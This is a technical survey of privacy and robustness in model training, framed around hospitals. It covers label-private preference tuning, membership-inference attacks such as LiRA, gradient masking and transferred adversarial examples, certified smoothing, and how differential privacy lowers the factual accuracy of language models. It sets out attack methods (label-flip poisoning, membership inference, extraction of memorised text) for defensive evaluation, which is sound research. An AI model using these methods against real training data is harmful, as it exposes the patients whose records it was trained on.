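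Two details can undermine the guarantee in either arrangement. First, developers usually fine-tune on the preferred answers before starting DPO, which leaks the labels without any noise. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning equally on both answers. The GPT-2 experiment fine-tuned on the preferred answers, so its full procedure was not private, although this doesn't invalidate the comparison between the two orders. Second, the unit of privacy is one label. If a doctor makes 50 choices that all reflect the same belief, the guarantee for that belief weakens to 50ε.

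If the hospitals don't trust the server, they have to randomise the labels themselves and prevent tampering afterwards. Digital signatures can reveal changes made in transit or in the database, but they can't stop a malicious hospital from signing false labels. Cheu and colleagues recommend enforcing honest randomisation, for example through software attestation, which verifies that a device runs the approved program. They also recommend cryptographic alternatives such as shuffling, where an intermediary mixes the messages so that the server can't tell who sent each one. The hospitals can then add less noise, which also reduces the correction factor.

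Finding tampered labels later is difficult because at ε = 1 more than a quarter of the honest ones are wrong too. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) instead proposes removing the K pairs whose labels would change training most if flipped, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. The choice of pairs depends only on the text of the answers, so it should also work with randomised labels and use none of the privacy budget, though the paper does not study privacy. The method helps most when the attacker targets those influential pairs. However, removing honest pairs also distorts training, and the explicit worst-case bound, which covers only log-linear models, is larger than the worst case with no defence.

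## Differential privacy and adversarial training in one model

The hospitals also want the finished model to withstand altered questions. Adversarial training helps with this, but it fits the model more tightly to its training records, which differential privacy is supposed to protect. DP-SGD can make the model easier or harder for an attacker to fool, depending on the settings. Nearly all the measurements come from image classifiers, so the mechanisms and the privacy accounting are more likely to apply to the hospitals' model than the numbers are.

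### How adversarial training exposes its records

Adversarial training aims to keep a model's answer constant in a neighbourhood around every input, but it can enforce this only around the training records. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured the resulting gap in robustness between training images and new ones. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with each pixel value altered by up to 8/255 of its range. When they attacked the model with alterations of that size, it correctly classified 96% of its training images but only 47% of new images.

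An attacker can use this gap to guess whether an image was in the training set. The attacker alters the image and guesses that it was in the set if the model still gives the right label. If half the candidate images were in the set, this guess is right 50% + (96% − 47%)/2, or about 75%, of the time. Song and colleagues reached 75.7% by using the model's confidence as well as its label. Against a model with ordinary training, their best attack was right 57.4% of the time.

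They tested six defences. Three train the model on inputs altered by an attack, and three train it to minimise a mathematical upper bound on the loss under any permitted alteration. The table gives the membership advantage, which is twice the amount by which a membership inference attack's accuracy exceeds 50%. Random guessing therefore scores zero and a perfect attack scores 100%.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Most exposed robust model | Ratio |
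|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (photographs of 38 people) | 11.7% | 52.1% | 4.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 29.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 51.3% | 3.5 |

Every defence raised the advantage on at least one dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the three defences that use an upper bound leaked less than ordinary training. This fits the explanation, because those models classified at most 90% of their own training images correctly and so had not learned the training set well enough to reveal it.

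To test the influence of individual records directly, Song and colleagues also removed ten training images at a time, retrained the model, and measured how much its confidence on the removed images changed. Across 60 images, the change was larger for the robust model than for the ordinary one. Leakage also grew with the size of the alterations used in training. The attack was right 66.5% of the time at 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255.

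The leak may be avoidable. On Yale Face, an extra loss term that helps robustness carry over to new images lowered the attack's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%, while accuracy on altered test images rose from 78% to 89%. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) proved that for a linear model on bell-shaped data, adversarial training can widen or narrow the gap between training loss and loss on new data, depending on the size of the alterations and the number of training records. But Hayes measures leakage by the average gap, which can be small even when a few people are badly exposed.

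### What a stronger attack found

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, repeated the comparison with the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which judges each record against its own history:

1. Train 128 models, each on a random half of the data, so that every image is in the training set of 64 of them.
2. For each image, fit one bell curve to the confidence of the models that trained on it and another to the confidence of those that didn't.
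3. Check which curve better explains the target model's confidence.

The attacks differ far more at a low false alarm rate than in overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image, a simple confidence attack was right 76% of the time and LiRA 80%. But when Li and colleagues allowed only 0.1% false alarms, the simple attack caught 0.08% of members and LiRA caught 25.7%. The simple attack mostly recognises typical images, on which the model is confident whether or not it trained on them, while LiRA finds unusual images, whose presence in the training data changes the model.

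Tests with LiRA confirmed that adversarial training leaks more than ordinary training. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.2% of members on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 23.8% after standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 34% and 69%. Adversarial weight perturbation, a variant that also trains the model to tolerate small changes to its parameters, leaked less than standard adversarial training, with 10.6% of members identified on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. It was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images. Li and colleagues conclude that among adversarially trained models, more robustness doesn't have to mean more leakage.

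Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that such tests often exaggerate the danger. The target models are overconfident on their training data, the testers set the attack's threshold using data a real attacker wouldn't have, and half of the candidates are members. If only 1% of 100,000 candidates were members, an attack that catches 23.8% of members with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 238 members and 99 non-members, so about 71% of the flagged candidates would be members. At the 8.2% rate for ordinary training, that share would be 45%. The absolute risk is lower than the usual test suggests, but adversarial training still increases it.

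Differential privacy with a small enough ε would rule out these detection rates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an attack can detect at most about 0.27% of members if ε = 1, and it can detect 23.8% only if ε is above about 5.5. This protection is the main reason to combine differential privacy with adversarial training, provided DP-SGD doesn't destroy the robustness.

### Whether private training makes a model easier to fool

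Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, concluded that differentially private training usually makes a model less robust. They trained two small networks on MNIST with various noise levels σ and clipping lengths C, without adversarial training. One of their attacks, the boundary attack, uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. On one network with ordinary training, this attack found an adversarial example within a distance of 1 for 19% of images. On the same network trained with DP-SGD at σ = 2 and C = 10, it succeeded for 98%.

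Their results also suggest that privacy itself may not be the cause. At σ = 1.3, the boundary attack succeeded for 22% of images when C was 1 and for 87% when C was 10. These two models have the same privacy guarantee because DP-SGD scales its noise to C. They also used the same learning rate, so each update to the model with C = 10 contained ten times as much noise.

### Gradient masking and transferred attacks

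Some private models in these experiments looked robust but weren't. The standard attack on images computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. With gradient masking, these gradients are useless to the attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Suppose part of a network outputs max(0, 100 · (x − 0.52)) for a pixel value x, and an output of 1 is enough to change the label. At x = 0.50 the slope is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, even though raising x to 0.53 would change the label.

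The gradient attack stopped improving after about ten steps against private models with σ of 2 or 3 and C = 10, and it never fooled them on every image. Tursynbek and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2020 and suggested that some privacy settings improve robustness. But the boundary attack fooled models with these values of σ and C most easily. Boenisch and colleagues found that the gradients of these models ranged from −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 for ordinary models, and included a larger share of exact zeros.

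A transferred attack avoids the target's gradients altogether:

1. Train a substitute model for the same task, with usable gradients.
2. Find adversarial examples for the substitute.
3. Give the same examples, unchanged, to the target.

If examples transferred from another model fool a target that resisted direct attack, the target appeared robust only because its gradients hindered that attack. In these experiments, the models on which the gradient attack had stalled were among the most vulnerable to transferred examples. Examples from private models with small C fooled other private models more often than examples from the ordinary model did. A tester should therefore include a privately trained substitute, since an ordinary one may understate the weakness.

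### Clipping length and learning rate

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, showed how much the outcome depends on C and the learning rate, neither of which affects ε. They took an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. They chose C and the learning rate for the best accuracy either on unaltered images or under attack. The table also includes their adversarially trained models.

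| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack of size 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy, tuned for accuracy | 94.6% | 16.0% |
| No privacy, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| No privacy, adversarial training | 93.4% | 83.1% |
| ε = 2, tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% |
| ε = 2, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% |
| ε = 2, adversarial training | 90.5% | 75.6% |

Without adversarial training, models with the same privacy guarantee can have almost no robustness or be more robust than the non-private models. A developer who looks only at ordinary accuracy would pick the fragile model. In a separate test at ε = 2 with weaker attacks, quadrupling the learning rate raised ordinary accuracy from 92.5% to 92.7% but reduced accuracy under attack from 73% to 27%.

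Bu and Zhang use a linear classifier to explain how clipping can help. A one-dimensional version of their example has one class centred at −1 with standard deviation 0.2, and another centred at 1 with standard deviation 0.8. The most accurate boundary is at −0.50, close to the compact class, and misclassifies 1.8% of inputs. If an attacker can shift each input by 0.3, the error rises to 11.2%, because many members of the compact class lie within 0.3 of the boundary. The best boundary against this attacker is at −0.29. It misclassifies 2.7% of unaltered inputs but only 6.4% under attack.

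In ordinary training, the widely spread class produces larger gradients and pushes the boundary towards the compact class. Strong clipping gives every record equal influence, so the boundary can end up further from the compact class. On this explanation, the robustness comes from the clipping, and the noise contributes little. Bu and Zhang found that models trained with clipping but no noise were also at least comparably robust in the linear setting.

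The result may not extend to networks in which every layer is trainable. When Bu and Zhang trained all layers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, alterations of 2/255 reduced one network's accuracy from 80–92% to about 1%, with or without privacy. They had not searched for robust settings in that experiment. All their attacks used gradients, so their tests did not include the checks that exposed masking in the MNIST models. Masking seems unlikely in the CIFAR-10 models, though, because their accuracy falls steadily as the attack grows, to about 1% at 16/255.

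### The feature-to-noise ratio

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer a theory of how the noise does harm when the network has to learn its own features. They study a small network that classifies inputs made of two patches. One patch contains a feature, a fixed pattern that indicates the class, and the other contains random noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one. The feature-to-noise ratio of a pattern is

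(length of the feature vector) / (standard deviation of the privacy noise in each parameter update)

With noise of 0.1, a strong feature of length 4 has a length-to-noise ratio of 40, and a weak one of length 0.5 has a ratio of 5. The part of the loss bound that comes from privacy is inversely proportional to this ratio and to the feature's share of the training data, so it is largest for features that are both weak and rare.

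Under attack, the bound on the loss gains an extra term of the order of

ρ · d^(1 − 1/p) · (T · C/m + √(T · d) · σₙ/m + √d · σ₀)

Here ρ is the largest permitted alteration, p specifies how its size is measured, d is the number of values in a patch, T is the number of training steps, m is the number of neurons for each class, σₙ is the privacy noise in each update, and σ₀ is the spread of the initial parameters. The middle part comes from noise that accumulates in the parameters. A fixed privacy budget requires σₙ to grow with √T, so this part grows in proportion to T. Training for longer at the same ε can therefore improve the model's fit while weakening its guarantee against attack.

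The linear model from the first section shows why leftover noise helps an attacker. It had 1,000 weights of size 0.01, and shifting every input value by 0.05 in the worst direction moved its score by 0.5. Suppose private training adds random noise with standard deviation 0.02 to each weight. The average size of a weight rises to about 0.018, and the same attack moves the score by 0.9. On an ordinary input, the effects of the noise mostly cancel, but the attacker matches the direction of each shift to the sign of the weight, so the effects of the shifts all add up.

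The formula is also consistent with C being important. At a given σ, σₙ is proportional to C, so a smaller clipping length C reduces both the first and second parts without changing the privacy guarantee. However, other parts of Xu and Chen's bound grow when C shrinks.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that the features are at right angles to one another and larger than the noise, that the batch is a fixed share of the dataset, and that the model never becomes perfectly confident on any test example. The extra term is also an upper bound on the loss, so its growth doesn't prove that every private model becomes more fragile. In Xu and Chen's synthetic experiments, more noise increased the loss under attack for some groups of inputs but not all.

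For real images, they lowered the ratio indirectly by adding a border and shrinking the picture inside it. At ε = 3 on MNIST, accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 97% with no border to 95% at a padding ratio of 50%, while accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 50%. At 75% padding, the figures were 86% and 1%. Robustness therefore dropped sharply before ordinary accuracy did. But the experiment didn't vary the privacy noise, so the smaller digits alone may explain part of the decline.

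### When public pre-training helps

Pre-training on public data can supply features before private training adds noise, which may explain much of the difference between the MNIST results of Boenisch and colleagues and the CIFAR-10 results of Bu and Zhang. It helps only if the private data has similar features. In Xu and Chen's model, the private data is the public data rotated by an angle θ. For one of the two classes, the pre-trained neurons for the right class then respond with strength cos θ and those for the wrong class with strength sin θ. At 22.5° these strengths are 0.92 and 0.38. At 45° both are 0.71, so the pre-trained features no longer favour the right answer for that class, and private training may start from a worse position than it would with random parameters.

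Xu and Chen tested this by pre-training on upright images and privately fine-tuning on rotated ones. A standard image network reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without rotation, 66% at 22.5° and 43% at 45°. These figures are for images without adversarial changes, so they show that mismatched features reduce ordinary accuracy. Only the theory connects this mismatch to robustness. The hospitals' starting model may have a similar mismatch if it learned from general text and the notes consist largely of clinical abbreviations. Further pre-training on public medical text would be a sensible remedy to test.

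### One record, several altered copies

A developer can avoid the conflict that DEF\CON predicts between DP-SGD and adversarial training by merging the two into one training step. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, use the following procedure, adapting a technique that De and colleagues introduced in 2022 to improve the accuracy of private models:

1. Sample a batch of records, as in DP-SGD.
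2. Make K altered copies of each record, using random noise or an attack on the current model.
3. Compute the gradient for the original and for each copy, and average these K + 1 gradients.
4. Clip this average to length C.
5. Add noise and update the model as in DP-SGD.

The order of steps 3 and 4 preserves the privacy guarantee. Each record affects the update only through one vector of length at most C, no matter how many copies it has, and DP-SGD's noise can hide a contribution of that size. Clipping each copy's gradient and then averaging would also respect this limit, but summing the clipped gradients could exceed it.

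Suppose a developer makes three copies of each note and treats all four versions as separate records. If their gradients all point the same way, the note can move the sum by 4C, but the noise is calibrated for a change of at most C. By group privacy, a reported guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ becomes ε = 4 and δ = 0.0003 for the original note. A patient with ten notes has 40 records, so even at ε = 0.1 per record, the factor in the patient's guarantee rises from 2.7 to 55.

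This mistake is easy to make, because saving the altered notes to the training folder before DP-SGD starts is enough to cause it. The privacy accountant does not detect the error. If the batch size and number of steps stay the same, it may even output a smaller ε, since the dataset appears four times larger and each record enters a batch less often.

The copies may depend on the current parameters, because those are already the output of private steps, but must not depend on other private notes. Blending two patients' notes into one example, or rewording notes with a model trained on the private notes without DP, would let one patient's data affect several clipped vectors.

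The same restriction excludes some other ways of reducing leakage. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) adds a penalty on the variance of the losses within a batch, which discourages the model from treating unusual records differently. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the share of training records that the LiRA attack identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 20% to 12%, and accuracy on adversarial examples fell by only about one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the share fell only from 67% to 65%. The method carries no privacy guarantee, and a developer can't simply add the penalty to DP-SGD, because each record's gradient would then depend on the losses of the other records in the batch.

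### What the combination costs

Luo and Li also tried DP-SGD with adversarial training and judged the combination unworkable. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81% to under 39%, and accuracy under attack fell from 36% to 24%. They used a clipping bound of C = 10, which also did badly in the MNIST experiments. They do not report ε, but their noise level was σ = 0.05, a twentieth of the most that one record can contribute, so the model gained almost no formal privacy despite the loss of accuracy.

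Bu and Zhang's results are much better. With adversarial training of the last layer, adding privacy at ε = 2 reduced accuracy under attacks of 4/255 from 83.1% to 75.6%, and accuracy on unaltered images by about three points. Whether the two methods appear to help or hinder each other depends on how well the developer tuned the models used for comparison. Compared with the non-private model tuned for robustness, private training alone added 15 points under attack and adversarial training alone added 30. If these gains added up, the combination would reach 98% instead of 75.6%, so the benefits overlap. Starting from the models tuned for accuracy, the same calculation predicts only 67%, so the combination does better than expected.

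Wu and colleagues aimed for a guarantee against any alteration up to a given size. Their system, DP-CERT, combines the training procedure above with randomised smoothing, a vote by the finished model over many noisy copies of an input. If the first and second labels get vote shares p₁ and p₂ and the noise has standard deviation s, no alteration shorter than

(s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With s = 0.25 and a vote of 90% to 10%, this radius is 0.32. In practice the system estimates the shares from a sample, so the certificate holds with high probability. Unlike the certificates against poisoned records, it needs only one trained model, so post-processing applies and the voting uses none of the privacy budget.

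The table gives the share of test images that each model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25. All private models have ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The DP-CERT models trained on copies of the training images with random noise added.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DP-CERT | Accuracy on unaltered images, DP-SGD and DP-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.6% | 88.3% | 95.7% | 98.1% and 98.1% |
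| Fashion-MNIST | 55.5% | 53.2% | 75.8% | 85.9% and 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 41.8% | 89.7% and 87.6% |

DP-SGD alone does slightly better than ordinary training on MNIST and worse on the other two datasets, which is more evidence that privacy does not always harm robustness. Training on noisy copies makes a much larger difference and lowers ordinary accuracy by at most about two points compared with DP-SGD. Copies generated by an attack raised the CIFAR-10 figure only to 44.3% and took much more computation, so Wu and colleagues recommend random noise.

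Even so, more than half of the CIFAR-10 images have no certificate at this radius, which is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each by about one brightness step out of 255. More smoothing noise allows larger radii in principle, but with s = 1 the certified share at 0.25 drops to 25%. Ordinary training reaches 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images, about seven points more than DP-CERT. DP-CERT also needs K + 1 gradients for each record during training, though Wu and colleagues found that extra copies barely helped. Each prediction then requires many runs of the model.

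### Language models

For language models, the evidence on this combination is indirect. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) compares ways of fine-tuning with DP. Updating all parameters, or training a small set of added ones (LoRA), balanced privacy and usefulness well, but prefix-tuning, which trains only vectors placed before the input, made the model much less useful. The paper tests attacks on the privacy of the training data, so it doesn't show whether models fine-tuned with DP are easier to fool.

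*Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 models often made them more sensitive to adversarial inputs, and does not mention DP. If the hospitals compared their privately fine-tuned model only with the starting model, they could blame privacy for damage that ordinary fine-tuning would also have caused. Suppose the starting model correctly answers 80% of questions with misspelt drug names, an ordinary fine-tuned model 70%, and the private one 68%. Privacy then accounts for two of the twelve percentage points lost.

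The rule about copies applies unchanged to text. The hospitals can create versions of each training example with misspellings, rewordings and irrelevant passages, average the gradients of all the versions, and clip the average once. The smoothing certificate doesn't carry over to text as directly, so the hospitals would have to gather evidence of robustness by attacking the finished model, including with questions that fooled a privately trained substitute.

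## What differential privacy does to factual accuracy

At a small ε, differential privacy makes a fact that appears in only one record almost impossible to learn, whatever the training method. DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy, also loses many facts that the definition would allow a model to learn.

### What the definition forbids

Suppose a model that never saw a certain fact would answer a question about it correctly with probability 0.01%. By group privacy, each record that states the fact can multiply this probability by at most e^ε, ignoring δ. At ε = 2, the limits are:

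| Records that state the fact | Highest possible probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | No limit |

With a larger ε, it takes fewer records to remove the limit. At ε = 8, one record could raise the probability to 30%, and at ε = 16 the definition sets no limit even for one record. If a model trained at ε = 16 still fails to learn facts, the cause must be the training method.

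### Measuring the loss in fine-tuning

The most direct evidence comes from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They used FactScore, a metric from *FActScore* (2023) that works in two steps. A language model first splits a generated text into short claims, each with a single piece of information. It then checks each claim against a chosen source, and the score is

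FactScore = supported claims / all claims

averaged over the generated texts. If a text about a drug makes ten claims and the source supports four, it scores 40%.

FactScore measures the share of a model's claims that are correct, but doesn't account for what the model leaves out. A model can therefore score higher by writing less or declining to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists further assumptions, including that every claim matters equally, so a wrong dose lowers the score as much as a wrong approval date. A true claim also counts as unsupported if the source used to check it doesn't mention it.

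Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, a six-billion-parameter model whose public training data contains nothing from after 2020. They collected 124 Wikipedia articles on AI, mostly about products that didn't exist before then, and 231 newer articles on science. They added 20,000 other Wikipedia articles because private training needs large batches. They trained a small set of added parameters so that the model would write an article from its title. The privacy guarantee applied to each sequence of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it was weaker for an article that filled several sequences.

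The team then asked each model to write articles on the new topics and checked the claims against the real articles. The table gives average FactScores.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy on other articles only | 30.3% | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the new articles, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Same, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
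| Same, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The model in the second row is a good baseline because it was trained to write Wikipedia articles but not on the new ones. On AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.4 points over this baseline, while private fine-tuning gained 3.5 at ε = 16 and 1.3 at ε = 8. On science articles, the gains were 3.5, 1.0 and 0.9 points. Privacy probably reduced the gains less on science articles because GPT-J had already been trained on other text about many of the concepts.

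All four private scores are significantly lower than the non-private ones if each generated article counts as a separate observation. That overstates the certainty, because several articles share each topic. In a stricter test that compared the worst article on each topic, the difference at ε = 16 on AI articles was not significant (p = 0.079).

The science result also depends on which model checks the claims. When a DeepSeek model checked them, the ε = 8 model scored 1.7 points below the non-private one at the study's usual sampling temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the private model scored very slightly higher.

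Human ratings support the main finding. Five graduate students in computer science rated claims from 30 articles on AI topics, half from topics where both models had scored at least 50% and half from topics where both had scored less. For the higher-scoring topics, the average truth rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 without privacy and 0.43 at ε = 16. The average rating for support in the source article fell further, from 0.54 to 0.32. For the lower-scoring topics, the truth ratings were about equal, at 0.18 and 0.17, but the support ratings fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The raters agreed only weakly to moderately with the automatic checker about support, so the order of the FactScores is more reliable than their exact values.

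The training runs also differed in batch size and number of passes over the data. The private models trained for 20 passes in batches of 4,096, and the non-private model for 15 passes in batches of 8, so the non-private model received 384 times as many updates. DP-SGD needs large batches, so a developer using it would face this disadvantage anyway, but a non-private run with the same batches would have shown how much of the accuracy loss comes from clipping and noise.

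### Fewer true claims

Ramesh and colleagues emphasise that where private models fail to learn the truth, they write false content rather than nothing or something generic. But their own counts suggest that the main change is a loss of true claims. They grouped similar claims and counted the groups. On AI articles, unsupported groups hardly changed, from 1,992 without privacy to 2,002 at ε = 16 and 2,011 at ε = 8, while supported groups fell from 1,198 to 1,103 and 1,019. On science articles, both fell, but supported groups fell more.

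A doctor using the private model is still worse off, because any given claim is less likely to be true. But the counts suggest that the model mostly still lacks the facts it lacked before training, and writes a full article anyway.

Some of the false claims also recur. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the non-private model repeatedly described it as a generator of molecular structures, and both private models as a video game. For AI articles, the ratio of recurring supported claims to recurring unsupported ones fell from 0.49 without privacy to 0.34 at ε = 8. The hospitals therefore couldn't rely on asking the model the same question several times and trusting the answers that agree.

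### Why perplexity misses the problem

Developers often judge private language models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model. In the GPT-J experiment, the private models often produced text with lower perplexity than the non-private model, although their FactScores were lower. Perplexity also didn't predict factual accuracy across individual texts on science topics.

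Perplexity can hide a large loss of factual accuracy. Suppose a clinical answer has 100 tokens and one of them is the dose. If the probability a model assigns to the correct dose falls from 50% to 0.5%, the loss on that token rises by ln 100, or about 4.6. Averaged over the answer, the rise is 0.046, which increases perplexity by less than 5%. A slight improvement on the other 99 tokens would offset it. Hospitals that chose their privacy settings by perplexity could easily pick a model that writes fluent notes with the wrong doses.

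### Pre-training with differential privacy

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal. *VaultGemma* (2025), a report by a team at Google, describes a one-billion-parameter model that was instead trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sequences of 1,024 tokens.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explained that the differentially private model of that name essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences mention. It nevertheless scored only 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Google's non-private Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

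Ramesh and colleagues compared the same models by FactScore and added Gemma 2 2B:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, ε = 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma scored significantly lower than both non-private Gemma models on the AI and science articles. On the science articles, it did no better than GPT-2, which predates those articles and whose training data excluded Wikipedia.

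The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 1B used a different tokenizer and a different data mixture with more multilingual text, and it learned by distillation, or imitating a larger model's token probabilities. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's training data but has about twice as many parameters, and *Gemma 2* (2024) describes distillation for its smaller models too. Some of the AI articles also cover products from 2025, which are too recent to appear in the Gemma 2 training data.

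Too little training is unlikely to explain the gap. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, or roughly 53 trillion tokens counting repeats, while Gemma 3 1B trained on two trillion. Without an otherwise identical model trained without differential privacy, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to privacy, but the 11-point gap on science is large enough that privacy probably accounts for a good part of it.

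VaultGemma learned some repeated text. Its developers prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and never got the next 50 back, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, GPT-J's training collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. This is consistent with VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which sets no useful limit on learning text that appears in five or more sequences. Google's training mixture also contained up to seven copies of some documents, and each copy counted as a separate unit, so a sequence with seven copies is protected only at ε = 14.

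### Hallucination and facts seen once

Even a model trained without privacy has a statistical reason to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a lower bound from the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. For n training documents, their simplest version holds with probability at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once)/n − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts)/(number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

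The first term is an old estimate of how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings and 20 of them were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts seen only once in the training data estimates how often a new document will state a fact that the data lacks.

A model is calibrated if, among statements it gives similar probabilities, those probabilities match on average how often the statements occur. Such a model has to give some probability to unseen facts. It can't distinguish them from the far more numerous falsehoods that look just as plausible, so most of that probability goes to the falsehoods. With a million documents, 200,000 facts that each appear once and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time.

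The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch. It assumes true training data with at most one fact per document, and a model that writes without a prompt. It also assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have equal expected frequencies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the equal-frequency assumption, the error term grows with the training set until the bound guarantees nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to models that answer prompts.

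Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once in its training data. In ordinary training, a standard dose that appears in hundreds of notes should therefore be safe from hallucination. Under DP-SGD, a fact that appears a few times may leave no trace in the model, so the private model can behave as if many more facts were missing from its training data.

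### How noise spreads probability

Privacy noise makes a model less calibrated, which lowers the minimum hallucination rate set by the bound. Actual hallucination may not fall, because the effect depends on where the probability moves. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced hallucination by up to 40% by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made their models overconfident about true statements. Privacy noise can instead move probability towards statements that never appeared in the training data.

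Ramesh and colleagues showed the difference with a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the word before it. They created 25,000 possible statements about which person eats which food in which place, and declared 2,000 of them true. They fitted the model to 200 true statements by counting how often each word followed another. Repeating some training statements modestly reduced the share of false statements the model generated, though not steadily. When they added privacy noise to the counts and set negative results to zero, the share of false statements rose as the noise grew.

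Suppose one person appears in five training statements, each with a different food from a list of 25. Without noise, the model assigns probability only to those five foods. A single statement affects three counts, so at ε = 1 differential privacy adds noise with a scale of 3. Setting negative counts to zero then leaves each of the 20 unseen foods with an average count of 1.5, for a total of 30. The five observed foods total only about 10, so roughly three quarters of the probability goes to foods that never appear with that person in the data.

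The bigram model is only an analogy for DP-SGD, which adds noise to gradients and has no step that turns negative counts into zeros. The team therefore also measured how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of GPT-J's next-token probability. The number was higher for the private models, particularly at ε = 8.

Flatter probabilities alone don't explain the false claims. The private models were also less certain on text from GPT-J's original training data, where their FactScores hardly changed. At ε = 16, the private and non-private models' sets of likely tokens overlapped more on that text (0.71) than on the new articles (0.62). Noise seems to do more harm when it changes which answer ranks first than when it only flattens the probabilities.

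The temperature tests support the same conclusion. A lower temperature sharpens the probabilities without changing their order, so it should close the gap if flattening is the whole problem. With Llama 3.2-3B as the checker, the gap on science articles between no privacy and ε = 8 was 2.8 points at a temperature of 1.0 and 3.1 points at 0.3. The hospitals therefore can't expect to recover the lost facts by lowering the temperature.

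### How often a fact must appear

To test the effect of repetition, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times in every pass through the data, with five facts at each frequency, and training lasted 15 passes. They considered a frequency sufficient if the average probability of the right answer was at least 50%.

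Without noise, a pre-trained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. A GPT-2 with random initial parameters did worse, needing 30 repetitions per pass even at ε = 1,311 and learning none of the facts at any of the stricter settings.

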